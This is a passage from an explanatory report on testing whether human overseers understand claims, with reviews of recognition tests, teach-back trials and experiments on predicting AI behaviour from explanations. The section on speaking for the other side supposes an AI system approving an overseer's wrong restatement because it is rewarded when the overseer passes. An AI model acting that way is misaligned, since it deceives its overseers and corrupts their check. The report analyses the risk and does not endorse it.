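| Changed meaning | "One drift was piled against the cellar door." | New | 73% | 52% |
| Distractor | "If it kept snowing the schools would be closed next week." | New | 90% | 86% |

A child who goes by words alone will do well on the first and last rows, where the words are either all familiar or nearly all different. Matching words fails on the middle rows, because the paraphrase keeps the meaning but uses new words, while the changed sentence has a new meaning though only one word is different. Royer and colleagues suggest that a poor reader who takes in a text word by word will fail on both. They also describe a reader who pays little attention to the words and fills in from general knowledge. That reader accepts the paraphrase, but also the sentence about the cellar door and perhaps even the one about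 the closed schools, because they fit the theme.

Sixth graders accepted 62% of the paraphrases as old, but they also accepted 48% of the sentences whose meaning had changed, so they told the two apart only slightly better than chance. Their overall score of 71% doesn't show this, since someone who recognised every original and every distractor and guessed at the rest would average 75%. An examiner who uses this method should look at the paraphrases and changed sentences, which test meaning, separately from the originals and distractors.

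Some evidence suggests that the method measures comprehension. Fifth graders' overall scores fell from 83% on texts two grades below their level to 70% on texts two grades above it. Scores also correlated with the children's results on a standard reading test (0.73 in the first experiment and 0.49 in the second), though Royer and colleagues warn that their samples were too small for these figures to be stable.

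Royer and colleagues also wanted to separate comprehension from caution. One child may mark a sentence as old because it feels slightly familiar, while another does so only when certain. So they calculated d′ (d-prime), a statistic from research on detecting faint signals. In its usual form it is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of old sentences the child calls old, F is the share of new sentences the child calls old, and z converts each share into standard deviations. A child who calls sentences old at the same rate regardless of their meaning scores zero. In the second experiment, fourth and sixth graders both marked 84% of sentences correctly on the same material, but their average d′ was 1.38 and 2.50 respectively. Royer and colleagues concluded that d′ showed a difference that accuracy did not. But half the sentences in that experiment were old, and on the usual formula a d′ of 1.38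 then allows at most about 75% correct. Either they used another formula or there is an error somewhere, so the accuracy figures seem safer to rely on.

Recognising a faithful restatement requires no inference. Royer and colleagues count this as an advantage because general reasoning ability then affects the score less, but it is a limitation for an overseer. Suppose the changed sentence is "Drug A raises the level of drug B by boosting the enzyme that clears B." A pharmacist who remembers that the original word was "blocking" will reject the sentence, but may still not know what to expect in a patient who lacks the enzyme.

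### Scoring what people write

The usual way to score a restatement that someone writes in their own words is to break the claim into separate ideas and check which ones appear in the restatement. The drug claim has four such ideas, the linked propositions in its text base. Two judges score each restatement without seeing each other's marks, and the examiner checks how closely they agree.

The percentage of verdicts on which two judges agree can be misleading, because they would agree on some by chance. Suppose two judges each pass 80 of 100 restatements and give the same verdict on 80 of them. Two judges who each passed 80% at random would be expected to both pass 64% and both fail 4%, for 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is (o − e) / (1 − e), where o is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.80 −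 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most examiners would consider this too low to refuse someone a job based on one judge's verdict.

Even a kappa of 1 would show only that the judges apply the same standard. Consider the answer "Medicine A increases the amount of medicine B by inhibiting the protein that removes B." All four ideas are present, so two careful judges will both give it full marks, but someone could write it just by replacing words in the original with synonyms. A more detailed checklist makes this problem worse because judges then give more credit for following the original closely. Someone who has thought about the claim may leave out an idea that seems obvious, or add a consequence that isn't on the checklist.

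Judges can also be too generous to restatements that use technical language. Non-experts tend to be more satisfied with an incomplete explanation when it contains jargon, because they assume the jargon fills the gaps. A manager with no training in pharmacology may pass a pharmacist who says "competitive inhibition" and fail one who says "it gets in the way somehow", although the second pharmacist may know just as much.

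### Trying to explain a zipper

Explaining how something works is the second of Hills's six abilities, and people tend to think they are better at it than they are. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe how they brought it out:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
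2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, connecting the steps in a causal chain.
4. They answered a question about each one that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding lower after they had tried to explain. Other researchers later used two of Rozenblit and Keil's studies to estimate the drop at 0.49 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average later rating would fall at about the 31st percentile of the initial ratings.

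The drop depends on what people are explaining. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, report that the original study found no illusion for procedures and a much smaller one for facts and stories. People who say they know how to cook pasta, or what the capital of a country is, are mostly right. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied 48 children in each of three grades and found the illusion about devices in second and fourth graders.

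One explanation is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want to know which button to press, so an account of radio waves would not help them. Someone who can work the speaker may sincerely say that they understand how it works. The wording of a restating test therefore matters, because "Explain how this works" can lead people to describe what the thing does. "Explain what happens inside it, step by step" is harder to misread.

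Expertise does little to stop people from overestimating their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which people with a degree overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics, such as how Wi-Fi works. An employer who chooses overseers for their qualifications may therefore get people who are especially likely to overrate their understanding of the claims they must approve.

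Later studies have found that people also rate their own understanding lower after trying to explain natural phenomena, historical events and government policies. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported this result for policies, and found that people's views also became less extreme. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio found the lower ratings again in close replications published in 2021, but people's views stayed as extreme as before.

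Trying to explain a device does lower people's ratings of how well they understand it, but this may not be because they discover what they don't know about that device, as Rozenblit and Keil thought. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one and then rated all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained and also for the other five. In a later experiment, the effect extended to a different subject, as people who had explained a zipper then claimed to know less about how snow forms.

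Meyers and colleagues also included people who explained nothing. These people typed out a paragraph describing a room in a house and then rated the devices again. Their ratings fell too, by about half as much as the ratings of people who had explained something. Part of the drop in experiments without such a comparison could therefore come from being asked the same question twice, which people may take as a hint that their first answer was too high. (Several earlier studies with comparison groups had found no drop in them, so the size of this effect is uncertain.)

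If explaining a zipper makes people doubt what they know about snow, then a drop in someone's rating of their own understanding is poor evidence of how well they understand any particular thing. The exercise makes people more modest, usually with reason, but it doesn't distinguish those who understand from those who don't. A meteorologist who has just failed to explain a zipper, for example, might wrongly lower their rating for snow as well.

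A change in someone's rating of their own understanding is even weaker evidence of whether their explanation is correct. Someone can confidently describe a bicycle whose chain runs round both wheels, and their rating may hardly change because they never noticed a gap. When the psychologist Rebecca Lawson asked people to draw or pick out the parts of a bicycle, many made this mistake, though a bicycle built that way could not steer. In the survey *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, over 70% of respondents said they could explain climate change. Only 41% could pick out the right definition and explanation when offered three of each, and some of those must have guessed. A restating test therefore has to check what the person wrote against what is known, rather than rely on how they feel afterwards.

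### Pilots and patients

Some professions have people repeat a message to check that they heard it correctly, regardless of whether they understand it. When an air traffic controller tells a pilot to climb to a certain altitude, the pilot reads the instruction back over the radio and the controller listens for mistakes. The pilot repeats it verbatim because paraphrasing would make a wrong digit harder to catch. A correct readback shows that the pilot heard the right number, which is enough because the pilot doesn't need to know which other aircraft the controller is keeping them away from.

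A patient about to agree to an operation is in a different position, because the decision is theirs. Doctors call the corresponding exercise *repeat-back* or *teach-back*. Despite the first name, it calls for restatement: Prochazka, Fink and colleagues, in *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent*, define repeat-back as asking patients to repeat the key elements of the consent in their own words. (Several instruments for judging whether a patient is mentally capable of consenting include the same request.)

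*The "teach-back" method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* gives surgeons a script for seeking consent to remove a gallbladder. In the ordinary version, the surgeon asks what questions the patient has, answers them and asks for consent. In the teach-back version, the surgeon says "I want to make sure I explained this to you well" and asks the patient to state the risks, benefits and alternatives in their own words. The surgeon corrects specific mistakes and checks again. The opening sentence blames any failure on the surgeon's explanation, which probably makes nervous patients more willing to try.

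Aaron Fink and colleagues tested repeat-back in seven hospitals for American veterans (*Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back*, 2010). They randomly assigned 575 patients to the hospitals' usual computer-based consent process or to the same process with repeat-back added. On a later questionnaire about their own operation, patients in the repeat-back group averaged 71.4%, against 68.2% for the others. The consent conversation took 2.6 minutes longer with repeat-back. The gain was largest for patients having surgery on the carotid artery in the neck, who averaged 73.4% with repeat-back and 67.7% without it.

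A gain of 3.2 points is small. On a questionnaire with 25 questions, it would be less than one extra correct answer, and the trial's p-value of 0.03 implies an effect of roughly 0.18 standard deviations. The trial was also unblinded, so the staff knew which patients were doing repeat-back and may have treated them differently in other ways. A hospital might still think the gain is worth spending two and a half minutes on repeat-back before major surgery.

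Even the patients in the repeat-back group, who had been asked to restate the key points to someone who could correct them, got more than a quarter of the questions wrong on average soon afterwards. Some of those questions may have covered details that nobody had asked them to repeat. Still, a patient whose file says they "repeated back the risks" may still misunderstand a good deal.

The trial tested repeat-back as a way of teaching and used a questionnaire to measure the results. Testing repeat-back as a measure of understanding would take a different study, in which researchers recorded each patient's first attempt before any correction, had judges score it, and checked how well the scores predicted something else the patient should be able to do, such as recognising which symptoms after the operation call for a doctor. A method could do well in one kind of study and badly in the other.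 If making the attempt helps patients remember, repeat-back will improve their questionnaire scores even if no judge can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

The two uses interfere with each other. Once the surgeon has said "no, the risk is to the bile duct", the patient's second attempt mostly shows that they heard the correction. An examiner measuring what the patient understood should therefore score the first attempt, though a surgeon trying to improve that understanding should keep correcting. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, which surveys such trials, describes one in which patients awaiting surgery for a narrowed spinal canal took a knowledge test and got feedback on it. They scored better on admission, on discharge and six months after the operation. The six-month result is good evidence of memory, but if the later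 tests repeated the questions from the feedback session, patients could have improved just by remembering the answers.

An organisation that trains its overseers faces the same choice. If it explains a claim, asks for a restatement and keeps correcting the overseer until the restatement is right, everyone will pass eventually, so the number who pass is a poor measure of understanding. First attempts are a better measure, and the organisation could easily record them.

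### Speaking for the other side

In all these tests, the judge compares the restatement with a written claim. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a version that doesn't need one. He called it the *ideological Turing test*, after Alan Turing's proposal for testing whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Someone states a view they reject, and people who hold that view try to tell whether the speaker shares it. Caplan was responding to Paul Krugman's suggestion that liberals could explain conservatives' views better than conservatives could explain liberals' views, which Caplan said anyone could test.

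Leah Libresco, a blogger who was then an atheist, tried it with religion the same year. Atheists and Christians each answered one set of questions as an atheist and another as a Christian, and readers guessed which answers were sincere. This was an informal exercise among people who chose to take part, so it can't show how well atheists or Christians in general understand one another. The design was sound, though, particularly because readers also judged sincere answers. Real believers sometimes sound unconvincing, so a score for imitators means little without that comparison. If Christian readers accept 60% of the imitations, the imitators have done impressively if the same readers accept 65% of real Christians, but much less so if they accept 95%.

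The test works best where there is no authoritative text to restate and the usual failure is caricature. If a critic thinks that people oppose a new tax only because they are greedy, readers will probably recognise them as a critic within a few sentences. But readers judge tone and favourite phrases as well as reasons, so an imitator who has picked up the right vocabulary can pass without understanding the view, much as a student can by saying "heat conduction". An outsider who understands the view very well but explains it in a philosopher's language may fail.

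Having people who hold a view judge a restatement of it doesn't transfer easily to claims made by AI systems. No community forms around the belief that drug A blocks an enzyme, so the only available judge may be the system that made the claim. If that system is rewarded when the overseer passes, it has an incentive to approve a wrong restatement, and an employer should avoid using it as the judge.

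### Restatements that a machine can write

Every test in this section relies on the person doing the restating themselves. Since late 2022, anyone has been able to paste a claim into a chatbot and have it reworded. The result usually keeps the meaning and avoids the original vocabulary, so it satisfies Anderson's definition of a paraphrase. An unsupervised written restatement is now weak evidence that the person has even read the claim.

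Language models may also affect people who write in their own words. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either a language model's summary or ordinary web search, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had used the model reported learning less deeply, even when the core facts in the two sets of results were the same. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, her account of the work, Melumad says that relying on summaries tends to leave people with shallower knowledge. She and Yun propose that this happens because people who search have to open several pages and combine the information themselves, whereas a model's summary has already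 combined it for them.

infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,501 evaluators read advice without knowing whether its writers had learned about the topic from an AI model or from web search. They rated advice from people who had used a model as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

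Writing advice is a kind of restating test, but the evaluators scored usefulness, and people can write unhelpful advice because they make little effort. According to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, the participants were paid the same however good their advice was, and might have behaved differently if they had felt responsible for the outcome. An overseer who has to sign an approval has more reason to try. But an AI system's explanation of its own work usually reaches the overseer as the kind of finished summary that worries Melumad and Yun.

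Studies of students have mixed results. *The calculator analogy* cites four large meta-analyses from 2025 that generally associate the use of language models with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* reports that undergraduates who used ChatGPT said they were more engaged but then did worse on a test than students who had studied in the usual ways. The effect probably depends largely on whether students use the model to check their own attempts or to avoid making any. Students' reported engagement is a bad guide to what they have learned. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives a reason to expect this problem to get worse. People tend to believe they know whatever they can easily look up, and they can now look up nearly everything by asking an AI.

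Universities that no longer trust written work can go back to oral examinations, which also let the examiner react to an answer. When a student says that the drug "inhibits clearance", the examiner can ask what clearance is, and a student who has only memorised a paragraph is unlikely to be able to answer the next two questions. But examining 120 students for ten minutes each takes 20 hours. Students who get different follow-up questions are not taking quite the same exam, and shy students may do worse than they should. Recording the exam helps with some of these problems, because a second examiner can mark it independently and the department can calculate how far the two agree.

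A quicker compromise is to keep the written restatement and spend three minutes asking the student about it. The examiner picks a sentence from the answer and asks what it means and why it is there. A student who wrote the sentence last night should manage this easily. If they can't, the examiner doesn't know whether a chatbot wrote it or the student wrote it without understanding it. Either is a reason for an overseer to wait before approving something.

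## Experiments on predicting from an explanation

When a claim is about how an AI model behaves, an examiner can easily check a prediction by running the model. Researchers who study explanations of AI have made prediction their standard behavioural test of understanding. For example, a person reads that a model rated a film review as positive mainly because of the word "funny", and then has to say how the model will rate another review.

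### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described two versions of this test in 2017. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, usually with an explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input. Some researchers ask people to change the input themselves, then check whether the model's output switches.

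Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both versions with two kinds of model. One kind sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward test had four stages:

1. People studied 16 inputs along with the correct labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back.
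3. They studied the first 16 inputs again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs a second time.

In both rounds of the counterfactual test, people saw an input, its correct label, the model's output and an altered version of the input, then predicted the model's output for the altered version. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original output.

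The basic measure is the gain in accuracy:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Someone who gets 20 of 32 right before the explanations and 24 afterwards has gained 12.5 percentage points. Without subtracting the first score, a researcher would credit the explanations with what people can work out from examples alone. Hase and Bansal's participants averaged 63% on the reviews and 71% on the income records before they saw the explanations.

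Some of the gain in the forward test may still come from practice, because people study the same 16 examples twice. A group that studied them twice without explanations would show how much, but Hase and Bansal did not include one. Their results may therefore overstate how much the explanations helped.

### Closing off the shortcuts

In three earlier experiments, people predicted the model's outputs for the same inputs whose explanations they had just read. Some explanations reveal those outputs. LIME, a widely used method, lists the features that counted most for and against an output, but it also shows the probability that the model assigned, so a person can read off the output without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on different inputs from the ones they had studied.

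People can also do well by predicting the right answer instead of the model's answer. Hase and Bansal's main review model was correct about 81% of the time, so on a random sample of reviews, someone who ignored the model and judged whether each review was favourable could score about the same. Hase and Bansal chose test items so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half, which lowered that score to 50%. In the counterfactual test, the change to the input switched the output half the time, so always answering "same as before" also scored 50%.

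They also made people answer every question. Some explanations are rules that cover only a few inputs, and such a rule would look excellent if people could skip the inputs it didn't cover.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took the test twice, and together they made 2,166 predictions. The table shows the gain in percentage points for each kind of explanation. The last two columns group the same predictions by type of test instead of by subject.

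| Explanation | What people saw | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The most important features, with weights | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the output rarely changes | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision boundary | Small edits that would switch the output | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
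| Composite | A combination of all four | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant at the 5% level. Even if no explanation helped, we would expect about one of the 20 comparisons to reach that level by chance. But the margins of error were mostly around nine or ten points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

One test item shows how an explanation can help. The model rated the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers", among other changes, but kept "funny" and "moment", which according to LIME had pushed the model towards a positive rating. A careful reader would therefore expect the rating to stay the same. Five of six answers from people using LIME or Prototype were right, compared with three of six without explanations.

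People also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. These ratings were not a reliable guide to how well people predicted outputs. On the reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The composite explanations were among the highest rated, but they produced no clear improvement in accuracy.

### Precision and generality

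LIME and the other methods in that experiment work from outside the model. Large language models can also explain their own answers in ordinary sentences. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) devised two measures for such explanations. (This is a different Chen from the first author of *Machine understanding*.) *Precision* is the share of new questions on which the model gives the answer that a person would infer from its explanation. *Generality* measures how varied those questions are.

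Suppose a language model's answer is that eagles can fly, and its explanation is that "all birds can fly". A second model generates related questions, and a person works out what the explanation implies for each.

| New question | Answer the explanation implies | Model's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can robins fly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No | No |
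| Can bats fly? | None | Yes | Not counted |

The question about bats doesn't count because bats are not birds. The model's answers match the explanation on two of the other three questions, so precision is 2/3.

Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions that count. Similarity can be measured by dividing the number of words two questions share by the total number of distinct words in both, ignoring common words such as "can". The questions about sparrows and robins share one word, "fly", and contain three distinct words in total, so their similarity is 1/3. The other two pairs also have a similarity of 1/3, so generality is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. An explanation that applied only to eagles would support a narrower set of questions and normally score lower.

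Someone who expects the model to say that penguins can fly has understood the explanation, but the explanation describes the model badly. If the examiner marks this prediction against the model's actual behaviour, the person loses a mark for the explainer's mistake and could wrongly fail. The examiner should instead mark it against what the explanation implies, as with the mechanical model of the heart.

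Chen and colleagues applied the measures to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, people made the inferences, and precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. In one inconsistent case, GPT-4's explanation was that bacon sandwiches were hard to get in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but a later answer was that pork belly was not hard to find. For a second task, choosing which of two replies people would prefer, GPT-4 itself made the inferences, and precision was between 85% and 93%.

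Chen and colleagues found almost no relationship between precision and how plausible people found an explanation (a correlation of about 0.02, compared with 0.38 between different people's plausibility ratings). An explainer that learns to give explanations people approve of will not necessarily become more predictable. Precision also doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody in this experiment made predictions without one, and people might have guessed many of the answers anyway.

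### When the explanation is partly wrong

An overseer usually can't tell how accurate an explanation of a model is. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much that accuracy matters by inventing an AI whose reasons they knew exactly. Two hundred people in the UK and US, all with at least a bachelor's degree, looked at wavy lines on a graph and predicted whether the AI would put each line in class A or B. A line belonged to class A if one place in it had a peak and to class B if that place had a valley. The place differed from line to line, and random peaks and valleys of similar size made it hard to find.

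The explanation was a coloured band over the part of the line that the AI had supposedly used. People still had to see whether the band covered a peak or a valley and know which class went with each, so the band didn't give away the answer. Baer and colleagues randomly assigned people to four groups, with the band shifted to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right place. Everyone had 20 practice questions with feedback and then 20 test questions without it. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

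| Overlap with the right place | People | Average test score | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50%. At 70% overlap most of the benefit was gone, and reducing it further to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Every group saw a band, so the experiment can't show whether a badly placed band is useless or misleading.

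People's sense of understanding fell much less than their scores. In the group with perfect explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%. The average score fell from 19 points above chance to 4 and then to 2.5. With perfect explanations, people who said they understood tended to score somewhat higher (the correlation was up to 0.43, depending on the rating). This relationship mostly disappeared in the other groups, so an overseer's feeling of understanding was least informative when the explanation was bad.

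Many people scored near chance even with perfect explanations. Of the 51 people who received them, 23 scored at least 16 out of 20, but only 12 of those 23 described the right pattern. Nine described a wrong one and two reported none. These 11 may have learned to connect a shape under the band with a class without being able to put it into words, much like Polanyi's cyclist. Of the 14 people who described the pattern correctly, 12 scored at least 16. Judging by this small group, a correct description of the rule was good evidence that someone could use it, but a wrong description was weak evidence that they couldn't.

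### Lucky guesses and near misses

Some people can pass a short test by luck if each question has only two possible answers. If a person guesses on 20 such questions, the chance of getting at least k right is the number of ways to do so divided by 2²⁰. This is 60,460 / 1,048,576, or 5.8%, for k = 14, 2.1% for k = 15, and 0.6% for k = 16.

In Baer and colleagues' two groups with the worst explanations, nobody scored above 15. If 98 people all guessed, about two would score 15 or more on average, so the best scores in those groups could easily have been luck. In the group with perfect explanations, 23 people reached 16, compared with the 0.3 expected from guessing.

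If the pass mark is 70%, about one guesser in 17 will pass a 20-question test, but only about one in 25,000 will pass a 100-question test. A longer test doesn't guard against someone who knows which answer is more common. If a model approves 70% of loan applications, a person who always predicts approval will average 70%, however many questions there are. Examiners can prevent this by balancing the model's outputs in the test, as Baer and colleagues did, or by setting the pass mark well above the score a person would get by always giving the more common answer.

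Tests with many possible answers have the opposite problem, because even people who understand a good deal may get almost everything wrong. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had 86 people predict an AI's next move in a game like noughts and crosses, played on a 36-square board where four in a row wins. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 36 chance on each move, so about three-quarters of guessers would get none of ten moves right. A person who usually picks the AI's second choice would also get none right.

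Koujalgi and colleagues give partial credit based on the values that the AI assigns to the squares. Suppose it values its chosen square at 0.90, another at 0.88 and a corner at 0.10. Right-or-wrong scoring gives zero for predicting either the 0.88 square or the corner, whereas partial credit gives a higher score for the 0.88 square. An examiner who uses this method should work out what a random choice would score. If the AI values nearly all the squares equally, as it might on an empty board, nearly every prediction will get a high score.

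The method also requires access to those values, which many commercial models don't provide. For models that write text, Chen and colleagues suggest mixing the real output with several fakes and asking the person to pick out the real one. Each fake should contradict the explanation. For example, if the explanation is that the model's summaries always include people's names, each fake should leave the names out.

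A related precaution is to withhold each explanation until the person has committed to a prediction. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), 124 people with no training in AI watched an AI play a strategy game and predicted which object it would attack next. Only then did they see the AI's move and any explanation of it, so an explanation could help with later predictions but couldn't reveal the answer to the current one.

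### Models that explain themselves

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared predictions made with and without an explanation, which Chen and colleagues had not done. They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first after seeing only its answer to an original question and then after seeing its explanation as well. All the questions had yes-or-no answers.

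With GPT-4's explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers out of 700, a difference small enough to be chance. On average, the explanations made them much more confident in their predictions, with ratings rising from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. For an overseer, such explanations may be worse than none, because someone who feels unsure is more likely to check.

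The volunteers' written reasons suggest why some explanations failed. People predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. Sometimes the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned, so they had no basis for a prediction. In other cases, a persuasive but irrelevant detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One person read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

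The follow-up questions also affected the results. When Hong and Roth added background facts to the original question, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When they reversed one of the question's assumptions, accuracy was only 36% without the explanation and 40% with it. A score of 36% on 100 yes-or-no questions is too low to be bad luck, so the volunteers must have relied on an assumption about GPT-4 that was usually wrong for these questions. An examiner who used only one kind of question could have reached a different conclusion about the explanations.

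Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, and explanations helped these models far more than they helped people. Averaged over explanations from three models, a weaker predictor improved by about 30 points and a stronger one by about 15. The stronger one gained less partly because it already predicted fairly well without explanations. Explanations also made the predictors less likely to assume that the model they were predicting would repeat its first answer, especially when that answer had been wrong.

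A language model made the same prediction as the volunteers on only about 60% of the questions that both answered. If both said "yes" about half the time, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.2. Language models are much cheaper to test than people, but these results give little support for using them as substitutes.

This matters for the next experiment, in which all the predictors were language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared model-written explanations with explanations built from *feature attributions*, which are scores for how much each part of the input affected the output. Three small open models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation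 added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and words, in a fixed template | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's justification after it answered | 2.8 to 4.5 |
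| Influential evidence, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning also ranked first when DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions, though Hong and Roth ran that check for only one of the three models. The rewritten evidence read more smoothly than the template but helped much less. If the same is true of people, an examiner should not judge an explanation by how well it reads.

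The large gain from step-by-step reasoning may have less to do with understanding the model than it seems. Hong and Roth gave the predictor reasoning from one model and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning from Llama-3 added 24.0 points when the predictor had to predict Llama-3, and an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, which helps in predicting any competent model. A predictor who learns the right answer will usually also have the model's answer, a problem Hase and Bansal had tried to remove by balancing their test items.

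The reasoning may also have leaked answers to the predictor. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The predictor could already read in the reasoning that the passage doesn't mention such an office, which nearly settles the answer. If many items were like this, the reported gain from step-by-step reasoning is too high. In a separate experiment, Hong and Roth trained a smaller model on the reasoning and then tested it without showing it any. They still found some benefit, and leaks are a less likely explanation there.

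### Rules against weights

Two common ways to explain a model are as a set of rules ("if alcohol is above this level and acidity below that one, the wine is type 1") and as a set of weights (each feature counts for or against by a certain amount). Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared the two in a study of 340 people recruited online. Each person worked on either wines or mushrooms and received rules, weights or a mixture. They first made 40 forward predictions of the AI's output, then completed 40 counterfactual trials in which they had to change one feature so that the output would switch.

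Some trials showed the explanation on screen and others hid it, which separates what people could read from what they remembered. In forward trials, people given rules scored 78.7% on mushrooms when they could see the rules and 63.9% when they couldn't. On wines they scored 74.8% and 63.9%. People given weights scored about the same either way. With the explanation hidden, they scored 72.3% on wines, higher than people given rules. But on mushrooms, where the features combine less regularly, people who could see rules outscored people who could see weights, 78.7% to 65.6%.

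Neither format was better overall. An overseer who will have the explanation at hand may do best with rules, while one who must work from memory may do better with weights. Hiding the rules from someone who will always have them on screen mostly tests memory.

People scored lower on the counterfactual task. On wines, people given weights switched the AI's output in 43.6% of trials, and those given rules did so in 26.8%. These scores aren't comparable with the forward scores, because people have to choose both a feature and a new value, and guessing doesn't give them a 50% chance of success. On mushrooms, the type of explanation made no significant difference.

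Two features of the study limit how widely the results apply. The rules and weights were simplified descriptions of the AI that agreed with it on 90% of the test items, so someone who applied them perfectly would score about 90% on the forward test. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also excluded another 300 people, nearly half of those who tried, for failing an initial check of basic questions about the display. An untrained group of overseers would presumably do worse than the people who remained.

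Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of how people reason in these tasks, based partly on interviews with 24 students who thought aloud. Some of the simulated people added up the weights in their heads, while others looked for the features that mattered most. On wines, where the numbers were larger, those who did the sums were right 48% of the time, compared with 73% for those who looked at the important features. These figures are estimates from a model fitted to people's answers, but they suggest that some wrong predictions come from bad arithmetic. An examiner who wants to measure understanding could give people a calculator or use rounder numbers.

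### From predicting an AI to making decisions with it

Overseers can usually see an AI's output and need to decide whether to accept it, so they seldom need to predict it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, tested whether results on a prediction task carry over to a decision task. In the prediction task, people used an explanation to predict the AI's answer to a question about a picture of food. In the decision task, people had to answer such questions correctly themselves, some with no help from the AI, some with only its recommendation, and others with its recommendation and an explanation. The explanations were nearly the same in both tasks.

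The explanations' results on the proxy task did not predict how well people performed with them on the decision task, and neither did people's ratings of trust and preference.

One of the pictures helps show why people's results on the two tasks can differ. The AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and its explanation made the mistake visible to anyone who compared it with the picture. In the proxy task, the person should go along with the mistake and predict the AI's answer for fries, but in the decision task they have to notice the mistake and overrule the AI. People can also skip the explanation in the decision task and accept the recommendation, whereas in the proxy task they have little else to use.

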